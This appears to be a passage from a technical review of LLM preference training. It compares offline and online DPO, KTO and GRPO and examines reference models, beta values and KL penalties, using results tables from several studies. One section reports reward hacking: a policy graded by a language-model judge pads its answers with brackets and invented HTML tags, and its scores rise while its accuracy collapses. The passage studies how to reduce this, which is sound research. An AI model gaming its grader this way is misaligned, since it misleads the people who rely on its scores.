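Training on fresh answers could also fail. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained online DPO on mathematics without resetting the reference model, the answers sometimes became extremely short, and the reward on held-out problems fell too. Faster training also made this collapse more likely. Early in training, short answers were more often correct than long ones, so the preference pairs favoured short answers. In stable runs the answers later grew longer, but in the collapsing run they kept shrinking. The researchers suspect that the starting model's tendency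 to write either very short or very long answers contributed.

GRPO kept the original reference model on the same task and still reached 58.1% on MATH-500. The reset therefore seems to solve a problem with online DPO rather than with online training in general. However, the two methods used different beta values, 0.1 for DPO and 0.001 for GRPO.

Both online methods reduced entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads probability over possible next tokens. When entropy is low, the policy writes much the same answer each time. In mathematics, entropy fell sharply in every semi-online and online run but appeared stable in the offline one. This could be misleading, because the researchers measured entropy on the answers used for training, which in the offline run came from the starting model. Adding a bonus for high entropy to the objective did not reliably keep entropy steady. Entropy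 fell less in chat, possibly because a reward model gives graded scores and so leaves room for gradual improvement.

In chat, the answers grew longer because the reward model tended to give longer answers higher scores. Lanchantin and colleagues therefore chose the checkpoint with the best reward after correcting for length, and the benchmark gains remained under AlpacaEval's own length correction. Online DPO with this reward model on chat alone also reduced MATH-500 accuracy from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on both tasks in one run, with the verifier for mathematics and the reward model for chat, gave 57.3% on MATH-500 and 65.6 on AlpacaEval. Both scores are close to those of the runs specialised for each task.

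### KTO, DPO and GRPO at different model sizes

KTO was missing from both of these studies. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared it with DPO and GRPO in a set of about 240 training runs on Qwen 2.5 models. All the methods ran in the same software with the same learning rate. The preference pairs for DPO and KTO came from the models' own attempts at GSM8K's school mathematics problems, so the offline methods began with on-policy data. GRPO generated four answers per problem and had no KL penalty. These are the percentages of GSM8K test problems that each model solved:

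| Training | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| GRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 | Not run | Not run |

At 1.5 billion parameters, GRPO scored 8.9 points higher than DPO, a gap much larger than the variation between three random seeds. The small difference between KTO and DPO is within the variation between seeds. In separate runs with five seeds per method, KTO averaged 50.5 and DPO 49.8, with standard deviations above 2 points.

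GRPO's lead disappeared when Li tested the same 1.5-billion-parameter models on MATH's competition problems, where GRPO and KTO each scored 26.6% and DPO scored 26.5%. The models had trained only on GSM8K, and GRPO's gain there did not transfer to these harder problems. Training on competition problems could give a different result, since Lanchantin and colleagues found a clear online advantage when they did so. Li suggests that much of the GSM8K difference comes from learning the required answer format. Format explains the odd scores at 3 billion parameters, where the untrained model solved 62.9% of the problems when the grading program accepted answers in any format, but only 10.7% when it required the standard one.

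GRPO needed more time and hardware than DPO because it had to generate answers. At the smallest model size, GRPO took 183 minutes to train and DPO took 4, so GRPO took 46 times as long and scored slightly lower. It also used two GPUs instead of one. The ratio of training times depends heavily on the setting. At 1.5 billion parameters, GRPO took about 84 minutes and DPO about 20.

Li attributes about 9 points to the choice between online and offline training and about 1 point to the choice of loss. Both estimates are doubtful. The 8.9-point gap between GRPO and DPO combines several effects, because the two methods also used different losses and only DPO had a reference model. The estimate for the loss comes from trials of 20 preference losses, none of which beat DPO by a statistically significant margin. But the trials were too small to rule out useful gains. The leading variant, ORPO, scored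 4.1 points higher than DPO, which was not significant after Li corrected for 19 comparisons. Changing the loss had a much larger effect among the online methods. Even with fresh answers, GSPO, which applies GRPO's correction to whole answers instead of tokens, reached only 39.6% after one pass, and another variant, CISPO, collapsed to 5.2%.

The study's findings on KTO are also limited because it used the same learning rate for KTO and DPO, and KTO usually needs a higher one. All the training used one kind of problem and one family of models. GRPO was not run at the larger sizes, so it is unknown whether GRPO's lead would have lasted. Rankings among the offline methods did change with size. SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model, was the worst of them at 1.5 billion parameters and the best at 7 billion, where it scored 85.8%.

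### GRPO with somebody else's answers

Lanchantin and colleagues had no offline version of GRPO, which would have shown how its loss performs on fixed answers. Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, trained one. A stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, wrote four answers to each of about 40,000 mathematics problems. Offline GRPO weighted each stored answer by its reward minus the group average, plus a small constant, with no clipping and no explicit KL penalty. The student was Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model that already solved most of GSM8K:

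| Training | Source of answers | GSM8K | AIME 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 94.0 | 16.7 |
| SFT | Stronger model | 87.6 | 6.7 |
| Offline GRPO | Stronger model | 87.3 | 6.7 |
| DPO | Stronger model | 94.2 | 13.3 |
| Online GRPO | The policy itself | 93.7 | 20.0 |

Offline GRPO made the model worse, while online GRPO kept it at about its original level. The fixed answers alone may not explain this difference, because DPO also used them and did not make the model worse on GSM8K. Offline GRPO also used a learning rate ten times that of DPO and five times that of online GRPO. DPO trained on about 1,800 pairs, whereas the other offline methods had about 75,000 answers. DPO and online GRPO changed the model's parameters at most about a tenth as much as SFT did, which might be why they preserved its accuracy.

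The AIME scores are too noisy to show which method is better. The test has 30 problems, so online GRPO's lead over the untrained model is one correct answer. An earlier DPO run in the same study scored 30.0%, more than twice the DPO score in the table.

Nikolich and colleagues also compared the directions in which training moved the parameters, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two updates in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. The similarity to SFT's update was about 0.74 for offline GRPO and 0.025 for online GRPO. The researchers conclude that fresh answers, not GRPO's way of comparing them, caused the departure from SFT. The size of the difference supports this conclusion, but the learning rate also affects similarity. Two SFT runs whose rates differed by a factor of ten had a similarity of only about 0.55. DPO's update was also almost at right angles to SFT's, even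 though DPO used the stronger model's answers, so a different loss can apparently change the direction without fresh data.

### Equal budgets for scoring answers

An online run usually uses more scored answers than an offline one. The extra scores cost little with a verifier, but a lot if each requires a laboratory test. In *How to Spend Your Oracle Budget*, Kalisz, Simons and colleagues (2026) removed this difference by allowing offline and online DPO the same number of scored structures to train Boltz-2, a model that predicts the three-dimensional structure of a protein. Offline DPO generated and scored all the structures at the start, formed pairs and trained until the model stopped improving. Online DPO divided the same total among several rounds and generated each batch with the latest version of the model.

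The score was the similarity between a predicted structure of the protein calmodulin and the known one, where 1 is a perfect match and anything above 0.5 indicates the same overall fold. With 100 scored structures, the two methods were about equal. With 1,000, online DPO averaged 0.71. Offline DPO stayed between 0.55 and 0.57 however many scored structures from the starting model it was given. This was worse than generating structures with the starting model, without further training, and keeping the best tenth, which gave about 0.60.

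With 1,000 structures, a typical online run took an hour and a half and an offline run took almost 22 hours, the reverse of the usual order. The offline run's time went to training on its fixed set, so the online method's lead did not come from more computation.

The online and offline versions also differed in their reference models. Online DPO reset its reference model to the current policy at the start of each round, which let it move further from the original Boltz-2, while offline DPO kept the original as its reference throughout. Kalisz and colleagues did not run an online version with a fixed reference model, so their result cannot separate the effect of fresh answers from that of reference resets. The setting also differs greatly from language modelling. Boltz-2 builds a structure by removing noise from random coordinates, and exact probabilities would require too much computation,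 so the researchers approximated DPO's log-ratios from the model's training errors. They compared the two versions of DPO on a single protein and did not test whether the improvement would carry over to others.

### How much a better loss can recover from fixed answers

With DPO as the offline loss, fresh answers explain nearly all of the gap that Lanchantin and colleagues measured. That gap would be smaller if another loss made better use of the fixed answers. Oh, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning*, looked for such a loss and compared it with DPO and KTO. Each model wrote eight answers to every problem in the MATH training set, and a fixed collection of these answers served for all the training. The scores are averages over seven mathematics benchmarks:

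| Starting model | Before training | DPO | KTO | New loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 38.8 | 47.9 | 46.2 | 51.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43.6 | 45.6 | 46.4 | 49.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 29.6 | 29.7 | 29.3 | 30.9 |

The new loss, future policy approximation (FPA), addresses a problem with long solutions, where a correct solution and a wrong one often share most of their steps. Making the wrong one less likely can therefore also make steps that the correct one needs less likely. Oh and colleagues found that the updates from correct and wrong answers opposed each other much more strongly in mathematics than in two datasets of shorter texts. An earlier offline loss weights each answer by its current probability, so it weakens the updates against a wrong answer only after that answer's probability has fallen, when the shared steps may also have become less likely.

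FPA weakens the push earlier by using the reference model to guess where training is heading. A language model computes a raw score for each possible next token before converting the scores into probabilities. FPA extends the change in these scores since the start of training:

predicted score = policy's score + λ × (policy's score − reference model's score)

Suppose a token in a wrong answer had a score of 2.0 under the reference model and now has 1.5. With λ at 2, the predicted score is 1.5 + 2 × (−0.5) = 0.5. The answer therefore already has a small weight, even though its actual probability has fallen only a little. As with DPO, developers can store the reference model's values in advance. Adding an ordinary KL penalty to the earlier loss helped less, raising the average on Qwen3-4B-Base from 46.3 to 48.4.

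On MATH-500 alone, replacing DPO with FPA raised that model's accuracy from 69.4% to 74.5%. This 5.1-point gain is about as large as the one Lanchantin and colleagues got by using fresh answers with the DPO loss, though on a different model. FPA reached 73% in about three hours on two GPUs, including an hour to generate the answers, while DAPO needed about 17 hours to reach similar accuracy. This comparison only measures the time to reach a given accuracy, and longer online training might still reach a higher one.

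The data and the loss therefore don't account for constant shares of the gap. With fresh answers, switching between DPO and GRPO changed accuracy in mathematics by less than a point, so nearly all of GRPO's lead over offline DPO comes from the data. With fixed answers, a better loss added several points. KTO does not appear to be that better loss, since it scored within four points of DPO in all seven comparisons by Li and by Oh and colleagues, sometimes higher and sometimes lower. Neither study tested KTO with fresh answers. Liu and colleagues did so in the humanline experiments, using the same prompts and reward model for the offline and online runs.

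## Experiments that change the reference model

In two of the comparisons above, by Lanchantin and colleagues on mathematics and by Kalisz and colleagues on protein structures, the online runs also replaced their reference model, which may account for part of their lead. Other experiments test the effect of the reference model directly by varying beta, removing the reference model or substituting another model.

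### Varying beta in DPO

Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, tested whether DPO's usual beta of 0.1 was a good choice. They trained two SFT models with 7 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, one from the Zephyr project and one from a project called Tulu 2. Each SFT model was also its own reference model. These are the length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval:

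| Beta | Zephyr's SFT model | Tulu 2's SFT model |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 7.57 | 8.50 |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 9.38 |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 9.96 |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 10.46 |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 7.86 |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | Degenerate text |

The best values of beta were five to ten times lower than 0.1, but performance fell quickly below them. Halving beta from its best value lowered the first model's score by 3.9 points and the second's by 2.6 points, and halving it again made the second model's output degenerate.

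A low beta helps because the SFT models started with the wrong preferences. Zephyr's SFT model gave the better answer the higher probability in only 43.5% of held-out pairs. A scaled margin of 1 means that the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities has changed by 10 when beta is 0.1 and by 100 when beta is 0.01, so a lower beta lets DPO reverse stronger initial preferences. The share of pairs ranked correctly rose to 49.5% at a beta of 0.1, 60.5% at 0.01 and 70.4% at 0.005. However, the model trained at 0.005 wrote worse answers than the one trained at 0.01.

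Liu, Liu and Cohan examined individual tokens to find the cause. As beta fell, DPO drastically changed the probabilities of a small set of tokens. A drop of 10 in a token's log-probability makes it about 22,000 times less likely. The token that ends an answer lost the most, so the answers grew longer. DPO's loss contains only the log-ratio of a whole answer, where an extreme change to one token can go unnoticed among hundreds of small ones.

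A single beta may also suit some pairs better than others. Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, adjust it for each pair. They estimate how a policy trained with a slightly lower beta would behave by extending the change in the current policy's token scores since the start of training, as Oh and colleagues did in FPA. Moving the scores slightly back towards their starting values gives the estimate for a higher beta. They use the lower beta for a pair if it would separate the preferred answer from the rejected one more clearly, and the higher beta if that would. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this raised DPO's AlpacaEval score from 40.3% to 46.4%. The pairs that got a higher beta tended to be those whose answers the policy separated poorly. Since beta also multiplies the gradient, some of the benefit may come from giving those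 pairs more weight.

### Beta and output format

DPO and GRPO can respond very differently to the same range of betas. Stylianou, Martinez Nuevo and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization*, trained small Qwen2.5 models to turn requests such as "make it warmer" into loudspeaker settings. A setting is a point on a square, and the model has to write it as two numbers in square brackets. About 90,000 judgements from listeners provided a map of how well people liked each point for each request. GRPO took its rewards from this map and gave any badly formatted answer the minimum reward of −1. DPO trained on pairs that the researchers had built from the same map. The table gives the percentage of answers in the correct format, on a group of requests about vocal clarity that the researchers had kept out of training:

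| Beta | GRPO, 0.5 billion parameters | GRPO, 1.5 billion | DPO, 0.5 billion | DPO, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 100 | 47 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 81 | 69 |
| 1.0 | 94 | 100 | 98 | 10 |

Stylianou and colleagues attribute the difference to which outputs each method evaluates. DPO compares the two answers in a pair and does not control where any lost probability goes, so it can go to malformed text that appears nowhere in the dataset. When a GRPO policy starts to produce malformed text, that text appears in a group and receives a reward of −1. The malformed text corresponds to answer C in the earlier three-answer example.

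The explanation is plausible, but the DPO results support it less well than they seem to. DPO has no gradient when beta is zero, so training should have left those models unchanged. The 0% in that row may be how often the untrained models used the format with the short prompt given to the trained models. The untrained models scored 54% and 100%, but with a detailed prompt that included a dictionary of sound descriptions. If so, DPO may have failed to teach the format in some of the other failures, rather than destroyed it. A weak penalty also can't explain why the larger model fell to 10% at the highest beta.

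GRPO's result with the penalty set to zero is clearer, because its reward still works without the penalty. It shows that a policy can keep a format without a reference model if the reward checks that format. The task is far narrower than ordinary conversation, where a program can't check most of the qualities that developers want to preserve.

In another experiment, the researchers used a GRPO-trained model as both the starting point and the reference model for DPO, with beta at 1.0. They also changed the preference pairs, which now came from the GRPO-trained model, with the best-liked settings added where that model had missed them. The larger model kept the format in every answer in four of five runs, but its score for how well listeners liked the chosen settings improved in only two. The best configuration averaged 0.58 over four seeds, compared with about 0.52 for GRPO alone, on a scale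 where 1 is the most popular setting.

### DPO-like losses without a reference model

Deleting the reference model from DPO leaves this loss:

−log σ( β × [log π(y_w | x) − log π(y_l | x)] )

Liu, Liu and Cohan prove that DPO without a reference model corresponds to maximising the expected reward plus β times the policy's entropy. Removing the reference model is equivalent to using one that gives each of N possible answers the same probability, 1/N, because every log-ratio is then log π + log N, and log N cancels within a pair. The KL divergence from this uniform reference is log N minus the policy's entropy, so penalising the divergence rewards entropy. The loss therefore still regularises the policy, but towards random text instead of a competent language model.

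Without the reference model, the length of the answers also affects the loss. Suppose a preferred answer has 300 tokens, a rejected one has 200, and both have an average log-probability of −1 per token. With beta at 0.1, the margin starts at 0.1 × (−300 + 200) = −10, so the pair has nearly full weight. If the preferred answer were shorter by the same amount, the margin would start at +10 and the pair would have almost no weight. The model would therefore learn mainly from pairs in which the longer answer was preferred. In DPO, both margins start at zero because the reference model's log-probabilities cancel those of the model being trained.

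Starting from Zephyr's SFT model, training with a loss that had no reference model scored 12.84 on AlpacaEval at its best beta, against 16.25 for DPO. The resulting model's answers were about twice as long as those from DPO. Training with a reference model that calculated the probability of each answer without the prompt as input scored 13.63.

Published methods without a reference model add something in its place. ORPO adds ordinary SFT on the preferred answers to a term that compares the odds of the two answers. SimPO divides each answer's log-probability by its length and requires the preferred answer to win by a fixed margin, γ:

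SimPO loss = −log σ( β × [average log-probability per token of y_w − average for y_l] − γ )

In the example above, both averages are −1, so length no longer matters. Lee and colleagues collected scores for these methods from the report that introduced SimPO in 2024. All the models had trained on UltraFeedback prompts:

| Loss | Reference model | AlpacaEval, Mistral-7B | AlpacaEval, Llama-3-8B | Arena-Hard, Mistral-7B | Arena-Hard, Llama-3-8B |
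|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Yes | 26.8 | 40.3 | 16.3 | 32.6 |
| KTO | Yes | 24.5 | 33.1 | 17.9 | 26.4 |
| ORPO | No | 24.5 | 28.5 | 20.8 | 25.8 |
| SimPO | No | 32.1 | 44.7 | 21.0 | 33.8 |

SimPO did better than DPO on both benchmarks, so DPO's reference model is not essential for good chat results. But SimPO's developers ran the comparison, and DPO with a separate beta for each pair later scored higher than SimPO on AlpacaEval with both models (35.6 and 46.4). Whether ORPO beats DPO also depends on how well DPO is tuned. In a setting comparable to Liu, Liu and Cohan's, ORPO scored 14.7, above the published Zephyr model, which was trained with a beta of 0.1, but not above DPO with a beta of 0.01. The results don't isolate the effect of the reference model, because each method replaces it with a different restraint.

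### GRPO without its KL penalty

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback and Verifiable Rewards*, compared GRPO with and without its penalty under two kinds of reward. They trained Qwen2.5 models on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K with Dr. GRPO, making one update per batch. In some runs a program checked the results. In others, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters saw the correct answer and graded the policy's solution from 1 to 5. The percentages are true accuracy on the test problems:

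| Source of reward | Policy size | Without KL penalty | With KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking program | 0.5 billion | 52.1 | 44.2 |
| Checking program | 1.5 billion | 72.9 | 72.4 |
| Language model | 0.5 billion | 20.7 | 24.2 |
| Language model | 1.5 billion | 1.9 | 55.5 |

With the checking program, removing the penalty did no harm and helped the smaller model. With the language model as judge, the larger policy's accuracy fell from 37.5% before training to 1.9%. Ackermann and colleagues observed this kind of reward hacking with the smaller policy, which began to fill its answers with brackets and invented HTML tags. The judge's scores rose sharply while accuracy fell.

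Learned reward models gave a similar but weaker result. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, the 3-billion-parameter policy won 44.2% of comparisons without the penalty and 52.8% with it. The two smaller policies also did better with the penalty. This fits the penalty's original purpose, which was to keep the policy where the reward model's scores could be trusted. A program that checks a number against the correct one, by contrast, stays accurate however far the policy moves.

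Kaddour (2026), in *Target Policy Optimization*, reports a collapse without the penalty even though the reward was exact. He trained small transformers from scratch to reproduce a sequence of symbols in a changed order. Each symbol had two possible values, and an answer earned a reward only if the whole sequence was right. An untrained model gets a sequence of eight symbols right about once in 256 attempts. The percentages below are the share of sequences with any mistake after training, with eight answers per prompt:

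| Sequence length | GRPO with KL penalty | GRPO without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 14.5 | 66.6 |
| 8 | 27.6 | 92.5 |
| 9 | 30.0 | Over 95 |
| 10 | 50.4 | Over 95 |

Kaddour had no pretrained model to preserve, so this penalty measured the KL divergence from the old policy that had generated the batch, rather than from the usual reference model, with a beta of 0.04. Such a penalty has no effect on the first update on a batch, because the policy and the old policy are still identical. On later passes over the same answers, it pulls the policy back towards the old policy. Ackermann and colleagues made only one update per batch, so this kind of penalty would have had no effect in their runs.

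In another experiment, Kaddour removed every group whose answers all had the same reward. These groups contain no information about the task, but removing them raised the error from 6.3% to 29.7%. On later passes, the KL penalty on these groups had still been pulling the policy towards the old policy. DAPO discards such groups without this increase in error, presumably because it has no KL penalty and generates other groups to replace them.

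The two sets of results are therefore compatible. Ackermann and colleagues removed a limit on total drift, which a reliable verifier made unnecessary, while Kaddour removed a limit on how far repeated updates could move the policy from its training answers. Kaddour didn't repeat this test on language models. His language-model runs, at 1.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, compared GRPO with his own method, and on GSM8K both used a KL penalty.

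### Using a stronger reference model

A reference model doesn't have to be the policy's starting point. Liu, Liu and Cohan also trained their two SFT models with stronger reference models, which had been through more training or had more parameters:

| Reference model | Zephyr's SFT model | Tulu 2's SFT model |
|---|---|---|
| The SFT model itself | 16.25 | 10.46 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 20.25 | 7.85 |
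| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 15.37 | 11.17 |

Each figure is the AlpacaEval score at the best beta. Zephyr started from Mistral 7B and Tulu 2 from Llama 2, and each did best with a reference model from its own family. With a suitable reference model, the best beta rose to 1.0. A higher beta keeps the policy closer to the reference model, which makes sense when that model is better than the starting point. But Tulu 2 ended up worse than before DPO when its reference was the stronger model from the other family. Two policies and two reference models are too few to establish that the shared family is the reason.

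Llama 2 and Llama 3 divide text into tokens differently, but DPO still worked when one was the reference model for the other. DPO needs only the log-probability of each whole answer from the reference model, so that model doesn't have to share a vocabulary with the model being trained.

### Moving the reference model during training

In 2024, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues introduced trust region DPO (TR-DPO), which updates the reference model during training. One version replaces the reference model with the current policy at fixed intervals, and the other repeatedly moves its parameters part of the way towards the policy's. They argued that DPO's loss surface becomes flat as the margins grow. In the worked example, the weighting factor fell from 0.5 to 0.35 when the scaled margin reached 0.6. Replacing the reference model with the policy returns the margin to zero and the factor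 to 0.5, so the pair regains its initial influence on training.

Lee and colleagues list TR-DPO's published AlpacaEval scores on Llama-3-8B-Instruct as 42.8% and 43.5% for its two versions, compared with 40.3% for DPO. On Arena-Hard, the two versions scored 32.4% and 34.7%, compared with 32.6% for DPO. When Lee and colleagues trained a smaller model on conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, both versions of TR-DPO moved the policy further from its starting point than DPO did. At the same KL divergence, both versions also performed worse than DPO with a separate beta for each pair.

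In GRPO, a reference reset changes only the KL penalty. Ackermann and colleagues tested resets in both methods on summaries of Reddit posts. A large reward model labelled the preference data and also judged the results, so the experiment had a known standard of quality. These are the percentages of comparisons that each policy won against the summaries in the dataset:

| Model | DPO | DPO with resets | GRPO | GRPO with resets |
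|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 45.9 | 45.5 | 62.2 | 78.1 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 68.0 | 66.6 | 68.5 | 76.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 48.5 | 49.7 | 54.1 | 70.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 71.6 | 73.4 | 82.5 | 82.0 |

Resets raised GRPO's win rate by 8 to 16 points on three of the four models and made little difference to DPO. Ackermann and colleagues suspect that DPO gained little because it has no reward model to exploit. For online DPO, though, Lanchantin and colleagues found that resets prevented the collapse in answer length described earlier.

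### Why resets might help

A reset may simply weaken the penalty. The best policy under the KL-regularised objective is proportional to π_ref × exp(r/β). If that policy becomes the new reference model and training continues to the new optimum, the result is proportional to

π_ref × exp(r/β) × exp(r/β) = π_ref × exp(2r/β)

This is the optimum for the original reference model with half the beta. In the earlier example, with two answers, a beta of 1, and rewards of 1 and 0, the better answer's probability would rise from 73% to 88% after one reset and to 95% after two. If resets did nothing more, a lower beta from the start should work equally well.

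Ackermann and colleagues tested this on the smaller Pythia model. They trained it with a range of fixed betas, and none produced summaries as good as those from the run that used resets. The optimum is the same in theory, so the benefit must depend on how training reaches it.

They explain this by how steeply the reward changes around the policy. If a reward model mistakenly gives one odd style of answer a high score and similar answers much lower scores, a policy exploiting that mistake sits on a sharp peak, where small changes to its parameters make the reward fall steeply. In their GRPO run, the gradient jumped after each reset and then shrank once the reward had levelled off. As it shrank, the policy became less sensitive to random changes in its parameters, and the reward model predicted preferences between the policy's answers more accurately. Each new stage of training therefore began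 with a more reliable reward.

The theory behind this explanation assumes that answers vary continuously and that similar answers have similar true rewards. Neither assumption describes text well, as Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge. They also point out that a reward model could be wrong over a broad, flat region, which their theory does not rule out.

A more direct test replaced the KL penalty with a penalty on the squared size of the policy's gradient. Estimating this penalty involved computing the gradient at the current parameters, taking a small step along it and computing the gradient again. Both computations used the same answers, which kept the added time small. In one setup, an update took 150 milliseconds instead of 60, while generating the answers took 7.4 seconds.

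This gradient penalty did better than the KL penalty in all their main comparisons. It raised the larger policy's GSM8K accuracy from 55.5% to 67.8% with the language model as judge, and from 72.4% to 75.7% with the checking program. Without either penalty, a model trained on competition mathematics with a checking program became slightly worse at the hardest problems after the first 250 updates but kept improving on the easiest. The gradient penalty prevented this, but the researchers did not report a run with a KL penalty on that task, so a KL penalty might have prevented it too.

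These results support the idea that avoiding steep regions reduces reward hacking, but they do not establish that resets work for this reason, because the gradient penalty is a separate method. On AlpacaFarm, resets performed about as well as an ordinary KL penalty on the two smaller models and worse on the largest, at 49.2% against 52.8%. The large gains on summaries may therefore depend on the task. Resets also need many more updates.

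### The argument behind humanline losses

In their humanline study, Liu and colleagues combined a moving reference model with a new form of clipping and tested the combination on DPO, KTO and GRPO. They started from prospect theory, which had already supplied the form of KTO's loss.

KTO uses prospect theory's account of how people value gains and losses, while the humanline argument uses its account of how people perceive probabilities. People tend to overestimate the chance of extreme outcomes and underestimate the chance of moderate ones. For example, if a gamble has a 20% chance of paying $100 and a 60% chance of paying $50, a player may treat those chances as 30% and 50%, which leaves the overall chance of winning at 80%.

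For a language model, Liu and colleagues treat an answer's log-ratio as the outcome. They prove that training on samples from some distribution Q gives nearly the right human utility if Q is close to the distribution that people perceive:

error in utility ≤ (largest absolute value of an outcome) × √( 2 × KL(perceived distribution ‖ Q) )

They then argue that a policy's own fresh answers are closer to the perceived distribution than answers from a better or worse model, which would explain why online training works well. If so, fresh answers would not be strictly necessary, since a developer could select from any set of answers in a way that imitates human perception.

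The selection rule rejects tokens at random, with a probability that depends on the ratio between a token's probabilities under the policy and the reference model. In a limiting case, the rule is no longer random and accepts every token whose ratio lies within a fixed range. The clipped part of PPO and GRPO follows the same rule, and on this account clipping works partly because it reproduces a human bias.

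### Lagged copying and early clipping

The humanline version of a loss makes two changes. The first is to copy the policy into the reference model every k updates, after computing the loss but before changing the policy's parameters. With k at 1, the reference model is therefore always one update behind the policy. If the copying happened after the update, the two models would be identical at the next step and every log-ratio would be zero. OAPL, a method for training on old answers, also uses a lagged copy of the policy as its anchor.

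The second change clips each token's ratio before it enters the loss. The range that worked best was 0.22 to 4.48, or −1.5 to 1.5 in logarithms. A token outside the range contributes a constant, so it has no gradient.

Humanline clipping is stricter than GRPO's own rule in one respect. If a token in a correct answer has fallen from a probability of 0.30 to 0.03, a ratio of 0.1, GRPO alone would still push the probability back up, but humanline clipping removes that gradient. GRPO then applies its usual, narrower limits to the remaining ratios.

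### Humanline results on chat

Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts. For the offline runs, a separate copy of the same model had written the answers, so the data started out close to on-policy. The online runs generated new answers about every 32 updates, which makes them semi-online in Lanchantin and colleagues' terms. The same reward model scored the answers in both cases, and the volume of training data was roughly equal. The table gives length-corrected AlpacaEval win rates, with uncorrected ones in brackets:

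| Loss | Offline | Offline, humanline | Online | Online, humanline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | 17.4 (14.1) | 22.2 (14.7) | 22.5 (19.5) | 22.8 (18.8) |
| DPO | 18.1 (16.1) | 24.8 (20.2) | 25.0 (23.0) | 26.8 (23.6) |
| GRPO | 15.5 (12.6) | 25.2 (18.1) | 25.1 (18.8) | 26.1 (21.6) |

The online versions scored 1.3 to 1.6 times as high as the offline ones after correction for length. The humanline versions closed that gap for all three losses without new answers. KTO gained from new answers much as DPO did, which the comparisons in the previous section did not cover. Adding the humanline changes to online training helped only slightly.

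The uncorrected win rates are less favourable, with humanline KTO almost five points below online KTO, partly because its answers were shorter. This gap largely disappeared when the offline answers came from a different model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. With that data, the uncorrected rates were 20.3 for humanline KTO, 21.9 for DPO and 19.0 for GRPO. This result is also better evidence that the method can use answers from other sources.

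Online GRPO normally learns from every answer it generates, but in these runs each group contained only the best and worst of eight answers, to keep the amount of data equal. The advantages were therefore always 1 and −1, and the runs did not test GRPO at full strength. Compared with offline GRPO, the online run took over 12 times as long and the humanline run took about twice as long, because of the copying. This made humanline GRPO more than six times faster than the online run with the same corrected score.

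Most of the improvement came from copying the policy into the reference model during training. Without copying, clipping was no better than ordinary offline training, but copying without clipping still fell short of the online score. For humanline GRPO, copying every four updates worked as well as copying every update, and longer intervals steadily reduced the win rate. TR-DPO-style resets did much worse, even at the best interval found. That interval was 1,024 steps, so the methods differed in both the timing and the lag of their reference models. The clipping range mattered less, and small changes to it left most win rates within one standard error of the best.

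The method needed retuning. Depending on the run, Liu and colleagues changed the learning rate or the limit on gradient size to between 0.1 and 4 times its previous value.

### Dependence on likely answers

The quality of the fixed answers still limited the results. Liu and colleagues trained Gemma-2-27B-Instruct with DPO on answers from two smaller models:

| Training | Length-corrected win rate | Uncorrected win rate |
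|---|---|---|
| None | 45.9 | 35.5 |
| Offline, answers from Llama-3-8B | 48.6 | 32.4 |
| Humanline, answers from Llama-3-8B | 56.3 | 44.5 |
| Offline, answers from Gemma-2-9B | 56.6 | 45.2 |
| Humanline, answers from Gemma-2-9B | 67.5 | 61.4 |
| Online | 66.5 | 74.2 |

The humanline version trained on Llama's answers did no better than ordinary offline DPO trained on Gemma's. Only humanline training on Gemma's answers matched online DPO after correction for length. Without the correction, a gap of almost 13 points remained.

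One useful predictor of the results was the average log-probability per token that the reference model assigned to the answers before training. The researchers sorted a dataset by this average and trained a model on each quarter. The quarter with the least likely answers, with averages between −1.03 and −0.36 (typical token probabilities of 36% to 70%), gave significantly worse results than the rest. Clipping removes more tokens from unlikely answers, so the policy learns less from each one. A developer can compute this average without generating any text, but it is an empirical guide and doesn't guarantee that the data will be good enough.

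### Less frequent generation in mathematics

For mathematics, Liu and colleagues still generated new answers, but less often. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct using GRPO with groups of eight answers, rewarding correct results and the right format. Ordinary online GRPO generated answers at every update. In the other runs, the policy generated answers only once every 64 updates but produced 64 times as many each time, so the total was unchanged.

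Ordinary GRPO did significantly worse on this schedule. The humanline version caught up with online training within 1,000 updates, and after 1,600 both solved 59.3% of the MATH-500 problems. Less frequent generation lets developers run generation, scoring and training at the same time, but it does not reduce the number of answers they need. These runs show that humanline GRPO tolerates long delays, but they do not show that it can match online training with a fixed dataset.

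Copying the policy into the reference model at every update had worked well for chat but made the reward collapse in mathematics. Copying it every 12 to 24 updates made training slower but stable. The researchers attribute the collapse to the smaller model used for mathematics, but those runs were also longer and used a different reward.

### Whether the results need the psychological explanation

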